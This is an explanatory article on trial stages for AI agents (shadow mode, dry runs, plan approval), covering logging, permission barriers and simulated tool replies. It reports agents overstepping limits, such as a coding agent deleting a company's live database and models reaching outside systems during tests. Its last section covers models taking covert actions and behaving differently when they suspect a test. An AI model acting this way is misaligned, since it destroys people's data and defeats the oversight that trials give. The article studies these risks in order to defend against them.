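# Shadow mode and dry runs as a trial stage for AI agents

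## What shadow mode, dry runs and plan approval are

Shadow mode tests a decision-making system on real work before anyone depends on it. The system receives the same cases as the people or older software it might replace and decides what it would do with each one. A program logs its decisions, while the people or older software continue to act on the cases. Software teams use the method for fraud rules and text classifiers, Tesla claims to use it in its cars, and hospitals test diagnostic models this way in what they call silent trials.

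Companies now also apply shadow mode to AI agents, along with several similar methods. In a dry run, the agent previews the changes it would make without making them. In advisory mode, the agent proposes an action, and a person decides what to do and does it. Under plan approval, the agent writes out its intended actions and may carry them out only after a person accepts them. If the trial goes well, the next step is promotion, the decision to let the agent carry out actions it could previously only propose.

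### What an agent is, and how its mistakes differ

An AI agent is a model, now usually a large language model, that calls tools in several steps to complete a task. A tool is software the model can run, such as a database search or a payment system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. The idea is older than language models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses the definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors.

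Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating until it finishes or needs a person. In its example, an agent handles a claim for travel expenses. It transcribes each photographed receipt, pulls out the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent, which does not know the cap, may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. Transcribing the receipt and fetching the policy are read actions, which only collect information. Submitting the claim is a write action, the kind a trial stage has to hold back, because it changes something outside the agent.

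A chatbot's wrong answer can do damage too, but a person has to act on it first. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts the case of Jake Moffatt, who consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Moffatt believed it and bought a ticket, but the airline had no such policy and turned down his claim. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

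PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had no such person to stop its coding agent. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports founder Jer Crane's account that the agent deleted the company's live database and backups on April 24, 2026, with a single call to its cloud provider. ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds*, also drawing on Crane, reports that the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, which is a copy of a system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found a connection to the cloud provider that had nothing to do with its task and, acting on a guess, used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, without any confirmation step. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. These details rest on Crane's word, and he has an obvious interest in blaming his suppliers.

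The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts helped to write, makes the same point in general terms: agents act autonomously, so people have less chance to step in before a failure causes harm. It is harder to tell how often this matters. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic. Of these, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These are estimates by a model with a limited view of what the customers had built, and some of the calls may have been simulations.

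### Four arrangements

The four arrangements differ in who sees the proposal and in who acts. The proposal comes from the agent every time.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who sees the proposal | Who acts | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden shadow mode | The agent | Nobody who decides the case; evaluators read the log afterwards | Staff, or the existing system | The agent's decision beside the real one |
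| Dry run | The agent | Whoever reviews the run | Nobody | A preview of the changes |
| Advisory mode | The agent | The person handling the case | That person | The proposal, and what the person did |
| Plan approval | The agent | The person who must accept it | The agent, once the person accepts | The plan, the person's answer and the actions that followed |

Shadow mode, in the strict sense, hides the AI's decisions from the people doing the same tasks. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) describes a version in which the AI and a human each decide every task, and the human does not know what the AI chose. If they differ, the procedure labels the task as one that requires a human. The share of tasks on which they agree must reach a target before deployment, or the system goes back for re-engineering. This takes the human's answer as the standard, which is open to dispute. *The Integrator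 Advantage* (2026), which lays out a 90-day plan for smaller companies adopting their first agent, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline". It expects the stage to also reveal missing data, fragile integrations, false escalations and correction work that employees had been doing unnoticed.

The clearest documentation of a dry run comes from GitHub, a code-hosting platform where users can run AI agents on events in their projects. In GitHub's *Staged Mode*, the agent completes its analysis, but the software skips every write and shows a preview instead. If the agent would have opened an issue (a ticket that reports a problem), the preview shows the title, text, labels and the people it would have assigned. An owner can also stage only one kind of output, so that, for example, the agent posts real comments while its proposed code changes stay previews. Because a dry run doesn't need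 anyone else to handle the case, it leaves a proposal for someone to judge but no human decision to compare it with, unless a person happened to do the same work.

Advisory mode corresponds to "Recommend" in *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deciding how much independence an agent should have. The agent analyses, and a human decides and performs any action of consequence. *AI-GRACE* also warns that a recommendation can have serious effects even if the agent executes nothing, as one did for Moffatt.

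Its next level, "Act with Approval", is a form of plan approval in which every consequential outside action needs explicit approval. Anthropic's coding product has a coarser form called Plan Mode, in which the agent shows its whole plan in advance and the user can review, edit and approve it all at once. In both forms the approved actions are real, so plan approval limits what an agent does without consent but isn't a trial run.

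Companies use "shadow" for different kinds of trial, so two firms could both report a successful shadow trial after testing quite different things. Freshworks, which sells customer-support software, offers a "shadow mode" for its email agent. The agent drafts a reply to each incoming ticket as a private note, which the support worker can insert into a reply, change or ignore. No draft goes to a customer unless a worker sends it, but the worker sees the draft before answering, so this is advisory mode. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* uses "shadow evaluation" to mean letting the agent make real writes to a stand-in target away from production, to check that the writes work.

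### How a canary release differs

A canary release lets a new system act on a small share of real cases before the rest. *Shadow mode deployments*, a blog post by nlathia, describes the usual method of turning the system on for perhaps 5% of traffic, then gradually raising the share to 100% as long as nothing goes badly wrong. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026), also a blog post, puts this stage after the shadow stage and also limits the kinds of action the agent may take. It recommends numerical thresholds for each expansion, including a minimum success rate and a maximum rate of rule violations, and an automatic return to the old system if the results get worse.

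Unlike in shadow mode, the agent's decisions affect the customers in that 5%. This lets the operator see what happens after the agent acts, which a shadow log cannot show. The tradeoff is not always acceptable. nlathia mentions fraud monitoring, where cases are few and each one matters, so a team may not want to send any of them through an untested route. He suspects that regulation may also be an obstacle to live experiments in credit scoring.

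### Where the practice comes from

These practices are older than AI agents. Offices replacing a payroll program have traditionally run the old and new programs side by side for a few pay periods, paying people from the old one and comparing the figures. Accountants and systems analysts call this parallel running.

Software that applies business rules to a stream of events does the same thing continuously. ezrules' *Shipping Rule Changes with Less Guesswork* describes a current version, in which each incoming event goes through both the production rules and a candidate rule. The caller gets the production result, while the candidate's result goes into a separate table. The usual alternative, a backtest, runs the new rule over stored past events and can miss whatever has changed since, such as a field that now arrives as text instead of a number. According to ezrules, the comparison measures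 how much the two rules differ but doesn't show which was right. If the candidate rule crashes on an event, the software also drops that event from the record without an error message, so the events that break the new rule are the most likely to be missing from its results.

Security engineers have their own variant, the report-only rule. Web browsers, for example, support a report-only form of Content Security Policy, a set of rules about what a page may load. The browser reports each violation but still loads the content, so the site's owner can see what the rule would have broken. ShadowAudit's *observe mode rollout* applies the idea to agents. The software checks every tool call against a policy and logs the verdict, but blocks nothing. The owner reviews the calls it would have blocked, tries a revised policy on the recorded traffic and then switches to enforcement. This resembles shadow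 mode, but it tests the policy while the agent is fully live, so it protects nobody during the trial.

nlathia's post comes closest to what people now do with agents. He recommends shipping any decision-making component in one of three states: off, on or shadow. In the shadow state the component does all its work, logs its decision and returns a default value, as though it were off. His team had classifiers that were to trigger automatic answers to customers, trained on old conversations with unreliable labels. They shipped them in shadow, sent no answers, and had people check a sample of the logged decisions. Within days they had figures for precision (how many of the answers it wanted to send were warranted) and recall (how many of the warranted answers it caught), all on live conversations.

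### An example: refund requests

An imaginary online shop wants an agent to decide refund requests. The agent can use read actions to look up the order, the delivery record and the shop's refund policy. It would also have two write actions, paying the refund and messaging the customer. Each request is either approved or refused.

The shop runs the agent in hidden shadow mode on 1,000 requests. Staff handle all of them as usual and do not see what the agent decided. They approve 700 and refuse 300. For every request, the shop records the agent's decision, the staff's decision and what happened afterwards, such as a returned parcel or an angry second email.

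A wrong approval gives money away, and a wrong refusal can create legal trouble. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that under Australian consumer law, a chatbot that tells a shopper they have no right to a remedy can expose the retailer to a claim of misleading conduct. The staff's 700 and 300 are counts of what they decided, and staff also make mistakes on refunds.

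### Counterfactuals and loops

nlathia writes that shadow data answers the question "what if this system had been on?" That is a question about a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the agent's choice been carried out instead of the one that was. A shadow log answers half of it. It shows what the system would have decided. For his classifiers that was nearly enough, since a person can read a conversation and judge whether the automatic answer fits. Whether customers would have behaved differently after getting the answer is something he leaves to a live experiment.

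The refund agent has the same gap, and money depends on it. If the staff approved a request that the agent would have refused, the shop knows how the customer behaved after getting the money back. It doesn't know how the same customer would have reacted to a refusal. They might have accepted it, complained to the bank, or never ordered again.

Engineers distinguish open-loop tests, in which the agent's choices do not affect what it sees next, from closed-loop tests, in which they do. A learner driver who sits in the passenger seat and calls out how she would steer while the instructor drives is in an open-loop test. If she says left and the instructor turns right, she next sees the road on the right. When she takes the wheel, the test becomes closed-loop, and if she drifts toward the kerb she has to correct her course.

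Hidden shadow mode and dry runs are open-loop. A canary release is closed-loop for the cases it covers, and plan approval is closed-loop once the person accepts the plan. Advisory mode falls in between, because the agent's proposal affects what happens next only if the person follows it. The distinction may matter little for a single yes-or-no decision on a refund, but it matters when the agent needs several steps. If the refund agent would have asked the customer for a photo of the broken item but the staff did not, no photo arrives, and the agent has nothing to base its next step on.

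## How an agent's action is held back and recorded

A language model only generates text. To pay a refund, for example, it generates a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs such as the order number and amount. Ordinary software reads the tool call, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. To hold an action back, developers change that software so that it logs some tool calls without running the tools.

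### Wrappers and permissions

The simplest barrier is a wrapper, a piece of code that stands in for the real tool. In the refund shop it would work like this:

1. The agent emits a tool call to look up order 1187.
2. The wrapper checks a list that marks each tool as read or write.
3. Looking up an order is a read, so the wrapper runs the real tool and returns the real order.
4. The agent emits a call to pay $40 on that order. Payment is a write, so the wrapper does not run it.
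5. The wrapper stores a record of the blocked call and returns a substitute reply, so that the agent can carry on.

In *agent-shadow-mode*, the software developer Mukunda Rao Katta describes building a wrapper after a mistake in a loop's exit condition caused his agent to send 140 emails in 12 minutes. He gives the code in a second post, *Run Your Agent in Shadow Mode Before You Trust It With Production*. Every tool call goes through a function that checks a switch. If the switch is off, the function runs the real tool; if it is on, the function writes the time, the tool's name and the arguments to a file and returns a preset value.

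Katta's library has no step 2. It blocks reads along with writes, so the refund agent would get a preset value instead of the order and have nothing to base a decision on. Step 2 is first on his list of things to add. His wrapper also covers only the calls that go through it, so an email still goes out if some part of the program calls the email function directly. A list of wrapped tools tends to leave out routes like the connection that PocketOS's agent used.

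GitHub relies on permissions instead. Its Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, run the agent with read-only permissions by default. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) says the designers wanted agents to have no access to secrets, meaning passwords and access tokens. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, when the agent asks for a write, a gateway only adds the request to a file. A separate program with write permission then reads the file, checks each request against a required format, a limit and a list of allowed operations, removes potentially malicious content and performs the write. Before that program runs, GitHub checks for malicious output in a job that has no permissions of its own.

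An agent that bypasses a wrapper can still pay a refund if it can reach the payment key. GitHub's agent has no such key, so a call that bypasses the gateway should fail at the receiving service.

### What the record needs

After a shadow trial the log is all that remains of the agent's decisions, and nobody can go back for what it left out. GitHub advises saving the prediction explicitly when the workflow makes it, and not reconstructing it from general logs afterwards. For the refund agent, a usable record would look something like this:

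| Field | In the refund case | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The customer's message and photo | To judge the request on what the agent received |
| State at that moment | Order 1187, delivered on 3 March, no refund yet | The order may look different an hour later |
| Model and prompt version | The model's exact name and the text of its instructions | Results from an old version may not hold for the new one |
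| Exact arguments | Order 1187, $40, to the original card | "Approve" alone would hide a wrong amount |
| Stated reason | "Item arrived broken" | To find right answers with bad grounds |
| Time | 10:02 | To show what had not happened yet |
| Human's later decision | A staff member approved $40 at 10:40 | To have something to compare with |

It is easy to leave the information the agent saw out of the log. Suppose the agent refuses a refund at 10:02 because the courier's record shows the parcel still in transit. The courier corrects the record at 10:35, reporting the parcel lost, and at 10:40 a staff member approves the refund. Without the earlier record, the agent's refusal looks like a plain mistake, although both decisions were reasonable given the facts available at the time. The shop can avoid this by storing the result of every read the agent makes.

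Katta's log records the tool, the arguments, the time and a few status fields, but none of the text that went into the model or came out of it between calls. He acknowledges this and points to other tools for recording why an agent made a call. If the software can't convert an argument to text, it stores a placeholder in its place and issues a warning.

The stated reason deserves less trust than the other fields. The model generates it like any other output, so it may not describe what led to the decision. It can still expose an error, for example if the agent approves a refund by citing a policy that the shop doesn't have.

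The human's decision arrives later and usually from another system, so each record needs a case number to match the two. GitHub adds that not every later correction is trustworthy, and recommends recording whether it came from a person or a program. If the shop has a script that refuses every request older than 30 days, those refusals appear in the same column as the staff's decisions, and a comparison that mixes them would partly measure the agent against the script.

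### Terraform's saved plan

Engineers who manage cloud servers have worked on the same problem for years. Many use Terraform, a HashiCorp program that creates, changes and deletes servers and other infrastructure to match a written description. Its "plan" command reads the current state, compares it with the description and lists the changes needed. Its "apply" command makes those changes.

In an example from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the user changes a single input value. The plan's summary is "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy", because Terraform can't edit the affected object in place and has to delete it and create a new one. An engineer who expected a small edit learns of the deletion before it happens.

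The user can save the plan to a file, which is close to what a shadow log should record. The file contains the versions of Terraform and its plug-ins, the input values, the state before the change, each object before and after, and sometimes a code for the reason, such as "replace_because_cannot_update". Terraform derives that code from fixed rules, so it is more reliable than a model's stated reason. Values not yet known, such as an ID that the cloud provider will assign, appear as "known after apply".

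HashiCorp warns that the plan file also stores secrets in plain text, even inputs the user has marked as sensitive. A refund agent's log would similarly contain customers' messages and payment details, so the shop would have to protect it as carefully as the original records.

When the user passes a saved plan to the apply command, Terraform performs the listed operations without asking for confirmation. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the file as approval. The user can't add planning options, because the file already contains the final decisions. Without a saved file, Terraform makes a new plan and asks the user to approve it.

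A reply in HashiCorp's user forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains how Terraform checks for changes between planning and applying. Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages, and each new snapshot of that record gets a higher serial number. A saved plan contains the serial number of the snapshot it was based on and an identifier for the whole series of snapshots. Both must match those of the latest snapshot when the user applies the plan.

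Suppose two engineers each save a plan when the serial number is 41. The first applies hers, which moves the number past 41. Terraform then rejects the second engineer's plan when he tries to apply it, and he has to make a new plan and read it again. Terraform doesn't check whether the first change affects the second plan, so it will sometimes reject a plan that would have been fine. One user posted in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* that he couldn't even display his plan while Terraform was applying it, presumably because the run had already changed the state.

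### Kubernetes' server-side dry run

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines. Users send their requests to a central program, the API server. The simpler kind of dry run happens on the user's own computer and only prints the object that the user would send. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) lists what this preview misses. Some checks run only on the server, which also fills in default values, merges changes in ways that are hard to predict and may let other programs alter the request. A request could therefore look fine in the preview but fail or do something else when sent.

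In a server-side dry run, the client sends the real request with a parameter that marks it as a trial. The server takes it through the normal stages, including authorization, defaults, merging and validation. The Kubernetes design document *KEP-576* (2018) specifies that the storage layer then returns success without saving anything. The user gets back the object the server would have stored. If the request tries to create something that already exists, the user gets the same error as in a real run.

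Webhooks made this harder to build. They are outside programs that the server calls while handling a request, and they can have side effects of their own, such as writing to another database. The server can't inspect them, so, according to Kubernetes, whoever configures a webhook must declare that it has no side effects, or none during a dry run. The server rejects a dry run that would trigger a webhook without this declaration. The documentation guarantees that a dry run has no side effects, but this depends on the declarations being accurate.

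A successful dry run shows that the server would accept the instruction, but not that the program would work. According to the documentation for Knative, a system that runs on top of Kubernetes, nothing starts during a dry run and the server does not contact external systems.

A dry run requires the same authorization as the real request, which is awkward for agents. An agent that can preview a deletion can also delete, and the two requests differ only in the dry-run parameter. A team using this kind of dry run for an agent would need the wrapper to add the parameter, since the model might leave it out.

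The receiving system must also support the dry-run parameter. In 2018 the Kubernetes developer Antoine Pelisse warned in *Create dry-run query parameter on CREATE/UPDATE/PATCH/DELETE handlers* that older servers would accept a dry-run request and perform it for real. He proposed adding the parameter early, before programs began to depend on it.

### What a person approves must be what the software runs

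Applying a saved Terraform plan carries out the changes that were previewed. A Kubernetes dry run has no such link to execution, because the user makes the change by sending a second, separate request. The user can include in that request the object's version number as they last read it, and the server will then reject the update if the object has changed since. But the second request could still differ from the one they previewed.

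That second gap matters more with a language model, which can produce different output from the same input. Suppose the shop's software shows a staff member a refund of $40 on order 1187. Once she approves it, the software tells the model to go ahead, and the model generates a new tool call, which may have a different amount. The software should run the stored call with its stored arguments, without using the model again. Katta plans a replay function that would do this with his logs.

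Along with the stored call, the record needs the order's version number, because a colleague may pay the refund before the call is replayed. The payment should fail if that number has changed. The software may run only the exact action a person approved, and only while the facts behind the approval still hold. If the action or the facts change, the software needs new approval.

Terraform users can review one plan and apply a different one. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* distinguishes a saved plan from a speculative one, which a team might attach to a proposed change for colleagues to read. Other people's changes can alter the outcome before anyone applies the proposed change, so HashiCorp tells users to check the final plan again.

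GitHub's staged mode follows a looser procedure. GitHub recommends running the workflow on a real event, reading the preview, adjusting the instructions and repeating until the output looks right, then turning staged mode off. The next run is live, and the model produces new output that nobody has reviewed. The project's owners have approved the agent's general behaviour based on some examples. This is promotion, and it needs far more evidence than approving a single action.

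### Staged mode and shadow evaluation

GitHub's usual order is a report-only agent, then staged mode, then shadow evaluation if the agent's writes need testing, and then production. GitHub says staged mode and shadow evaluation are not interchangeable, because staged mode tests the agent's decisions and shadow evaluation tests its writes.

If a customer sends two messages about the same broken lamp, each message might start its own run of the refund agent. In staged mode, a reviewer who reads the previews one at a time sees two $40 refunds, each reasonable on its own. If both runs write to a test payment account, the account shows $80 in refunds. GitHub lists simultaneous runs and duplicate writes among the reasons to use shadow evaluation, along with permissions and writes that cross from one project to another. But the test account would also accept a refund the customer didn't deserve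 without any error, so a clean shadow evaluation is poor evidence of good judgment.

GitHub suggests using three repositories, which are project folders that keep a history of changes. One holds the live events and the later human decisions, another holds the agent's predictions and reports, and a temporary one receives the trial writes. GitHub advises keeping the temporary repository small and disposable so that people don't mistake its contents for the real record.

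### Where the barrier fails

Some reads also change something. Opening a message can mark it as read, and following a single-use link uses it up. One of the services that Katta's agent called charged for every request. Even checking a request can have an effect. The Kubernetes design document mentions quotas, where the component that checks whether a request fits within the limit also changes the amount left. Some tools read and write in a single call. A wrapper can only block or allow the whole call, so the developer has to split the tool in two.

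In GitHub's staged mode, all built-in outputs appear as previews, but a team can add its own outputs, such as a job that sends a message to the chat service Slack. For these, GitHub only sets a variable that indicates staged mode, and the job's own code has to check it. If the author forgets to include that check, a staged run sends a real message. The default for tools that nobody has classified is therefore important. Kubernetes rejects a dry run that would trigger an undeclared webhook, whereas Katta's library lets a function run if nobody registered it. The Kubernetes default is better for an agent, so the wrapper should treat a tool as a write until someone has checked it.

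A version check can miss changes made outside the system that keeps the version number. Terraform's serial number tracks Terraform's own snapshots. If someone alters a server by hand through the cloud provider's website after an engineer saves a plan, Terraform takes no new snapshot, so the numbers still match. Terraform does report such outside changes, but it does so when it makes a plan. For automatic approval, HashiCorp recommends making sure that nobody can change the infrastructure by another route. A plan can also be inaccurate without any interference. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* gives a case where the plan listed two changes but Terraform made only one, because it had to read some data again while applying the plan. That error was harmless. The refund shop could have a more serious one if the customer's bank reversed the original payment while the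 refund was waiting for approval. The order's version number wouldn't change, so the refund would go through and the customer would get the money twice.

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, with the same cause.

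Before its own trial starts, a shop can check for an open connection by having the agent's software attempt a harmless write, such as an email to an address the shop owns. It can then look in both that inbox and the log. If the log shows a blocked call but the email arrives, the barrier doesn't work. The shop should repeat the test for each write tool and whenever someone adds a tool or changes a setting.

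## What the agent sees after an action that was not carried out

An agent that works in several steps needs some reply to its first write before it can choose the next step.

In the example of order 1187, the agent calls the payment tool to refund the customer $40 for a lamp, and then has to write to her. If she has closed the card she paid with, the payment company would reject the refund. In live use the agent would receive the rejection, and a good agent would ask her how else she would like to be paid. In shadow mode the wrapper blocks the refund before it reaches the payment company, so there is no rejection to pass on to the agent, and the software has to do something else in its place.

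When the agent's action is not carried out, the trial system can end the run, return a fixed reply, have a language model invent a reply, run the action on a copy of the shop's data, or wait for the staff to act and continue from what they did.

### Ending the run at the first write

The wrapper can log the call without carrying it out, then stop the agent. For order 1187 the log has one entry, a $40 payment to the original card, which the shop can compare with the staff's decision. Everything the agent read before that point was real. Stopping there is enough for an agent that makes one write per case.

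For other agents, the log is incomplete. The shop does not see the message to the customer, or what the agent would do if the payment were rejected. The trial also could not catch a runaway loop like the one in Katta's email agent, because the run would end after one correct email.

The order in which the agent works also affects which cases are missing from the comparison. If it sends a holding message before deciding on the refund, the run ends without a decision and the case is left out. An agent probably does this more often when a request is unclear, so the remaining cases would be the easier ones, and the agreement rate (the share of cases in which the agent proposed what the staff did) would be misleadingly high.

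### Returning a fixed reply

Katta's wrapper, which comes in two slightly different versions, returns a preset value to the agent when an action is not carried out. In one version, the value is empty unless the developer sets another, and Katta suggests one that keeps the agent going, such as a status of "ok".

If every call gets a fixed "ok" in reply, the agent handling order 1187 writes to the customer that her $40 is on its way. The shop can check whether the message has the right amount and a suitable tone, and it can count the calls to detect an endless loop. But the message is false because no money was sent, and the agent had no way of knowing that. A fixed "ok" tests only the cases in which every action succeeds.

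The shop could run the case again with a fixed "card closed" reply. The other version of Katta's library allows this by letting the developer supply a function that picks a reply based on the tool and its arguments. But someone has to think of each failure in advance, and the results can't show how often it would happen in practice.

Fixed replies can also conflict with real reads. After getting "ok", the agent may look up order 1187 to confirm the refund and find none. It might attempt a second refund or report a fault to a person, and the log would contain an error that the test caused. To prevent this, the software would have to record each blocked write and include it in later reads, which amounts to building a small copy of the order system.

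Katta warns that when an agent's later decisions depend on what its tools return, they won't match its live decisions. His fixed replies also reveal that the agent is in a trial. One default reply includes a field named "shadow" set to true, and his example of a custom reply has the ID "shadow-00000".

### Having a language model invent the reply

ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues presented in 2023, is the best-known early system of this kind. A developer writes a description of each tool, and a language model generates replies the tool might return. Another model then reads the whole run and judges whether the agent did something harmful. The team built 144 test cases with 36 tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found would be real failures outside the test. This makes ToolEmu useful for finding problems without building or connecting tools, but almost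 a third of the failures were doubtful, so it is a weak basis for estimating how often an agent fails.

In the lamp case, the model simulating the payment tool would probably return a success message with a made-up reference number, though it might sometimes return a rejection. Either reply is a guess, because the model has no information about the card. The shop could run the case 50 times and find reactions it had not expected, but the mix of successes and rejections would not show how often the payment company accepts or rejects such payments.

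Newer models produce more convincing replies. According to *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), they can generate realistic feedback without the real system when given the history so far, the tool's specification, an example run and the reply format. Convincing replies can still hide mistakes in the data behind them. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments. Seven models received the tool's code and the full data before each call, and had to produce the reply and a list of changes to the data. Both were then compared with the results of running the code.

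The seven models got the data right in 99 to 100% of the calls that should have changed nothing, but in only 10 to 23% of the calls that should have changed something. In the second group, five of them still produced exactly the right reply 64 to 82% of the time, and the other two lost marks mostly for formatting. The test is strict, because some calls store the time, which a model can't know without running the code, and 250 of the 300 calls that changed data involved at least three changes. With a single change, the models got 36 to 72% right.

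A mismatch between the reply and the data could mislead the shop. A refund marks the order as refunded, reduces the amount that can still be refunded and adds an entry to the payment log. A model could reply correctly that it had refunded $40 but leave the refundable amount at $40. If the agent then issued the refund again, the simulated payment would go through, and nothing the agent received would show the error.

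The customer's replies have to be invented too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models at playing the customer in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents with 165 airline and shop tasks. The models were too cooperative. They gave all their details at once, and when the agent made a mistake they adjusted without objecting, where people would push back. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human customers, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The people were paid participants acting out a script, so real customers may differ even more from the models.

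Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on the shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so a shop couldn't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Running the action on a copy

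The shop could instead connect the agent's write tools to a copy of its order database and a test payment account. The refund for order 1187 goes through on the copy. If the agent looks up the order again, it finds the refund, and a second attempt fails because there is nothing left to refund. The agent can finish the task, and a reviewer can check the final state of the order.

The closed card is still a problem because the test account accepts the payment, so the agent again promises the customer $40 that she would not receive. The copy covers only the shop's own records, not the payment company, the courier or the customer.

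The copy also has to date from the right moment. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from employees' work at the company. They kept each project's code as it was at the time of the run, including files not yet added to the project's history, and could use only runs for which they had the full code. When a command needed nothing from outside, the simulator could run it on this copy and return the actual result. For everything else, a language model wrote the reply, using the original run, a database of earlier calls and replies, and read-only access to network services.

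In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one in random order and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated replies, so a different judge might have noticed things it missed. Even a realistic reply may differ from what the real system would have returned.

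When a company can't copy a service, it can build an imitation. In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) imitated applications including Slack and Instagram. They opened test accounts and sent the live services both valid requests and deliberately faulty ones, with missing fields, wrong types or contradictory settings. A language model then wrote a program that reproduced the recorded behaviour, including the error messages. The program saves changes between calls, so a calendar event that an agent creates early in a task still exists later. Its replies come from code that a developer can inspect and test. The shop could imitate its payment service this way, and the imitation would return the "card closed" error if someone had triggered that error while collecting examples.

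Copies also tend to be tidier than the systems they imitate. *WebForge* (2026) describes generated websites for testing browser agents, with pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays added because controlled test sites usually lack them. The refund shop might similarly make its test payment service time out as often as the real one.

### Continuing from what the staff did

The last option is to wait. The agent proposes the $40 payment, and the software logs it and pauses the run. At 10:40 a staff member approves the refund, the payment company rejects it, and she writes to the customer to ask for bank details. Once the payment fails, the software adds the real rejection to the agent's history and prompts the agent for its next step. The shop can then compare the agent's message with hers. The agent learns about the closed card without anyone having to predict or simulate the rejection.

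This method tests each step separately, using the staff's actions as the agent's history. It can't show how the agent would deal with its own mistakes, because the software replaces them with what the staff did. If the agent tried to pay $400, its history would still show the staff's $40 payment. In a five-step task, a mistake at the first step would therefore not affect the other four.

The method also causes problems when the agent and the staff member disagree. Suppose the agent refuses the refund and the staff member pays it. The software can rewrite the history so that the agent appears to have approved the payment, but then the agent continues from a decision it never made. Or it can record that a colleague paid, which reveals the staff's decision to the agent. The shop should at least report later steps separately for the cases where the first decisions matched.

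To measure the effect of a borrowed history, Williams and colleagues' main experiment took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. From these replies they predicted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after the newer model's release. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly in 84% of cases. Where they could compare their method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

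They then compared GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 continuing its own. The difference in conversation history alone would have put their worst prediction off by a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the replay setup and the live product caused much larger errors. The largest was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. It was 21 times more common after release than they had predicted.

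So another model's history was less of a problem than an unrealistic environment. This may not hold for the refund shop, because a staff member and an agent could differ far more in how they handle a case than GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which are closely related. In a test the team had registered in advance, the method's forecasts were also no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

For the refund agent, ending the run at the payment is a sensible start because most of the money depends on that step. If the shop then wants to test the messages, it can continue the run from the staff's actions in cases where the agent and the staff made the same decision. It can also use a copy with deliberate failures to see how the agent recovers.

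### Whether the agent behaves the same in a rehearsal

All five options assume that the agent would act the same way outside the trial. An agent that is careful only during tests would pass the trial and then cause trouble once its actions were real. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, and they study whether this changes its behaviour.

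Models are good at recognizing ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own runs and classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the runs from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Formatting, such as exam-style questions, often gave the tests away. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could also separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six models studied. This means the models contain the information, but it doesn't prove they act on it.

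*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether models act differently when they suspect a test. The researchers trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking a rule. Across 26 kinds of test, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it mentioned a possible test and more common if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests.

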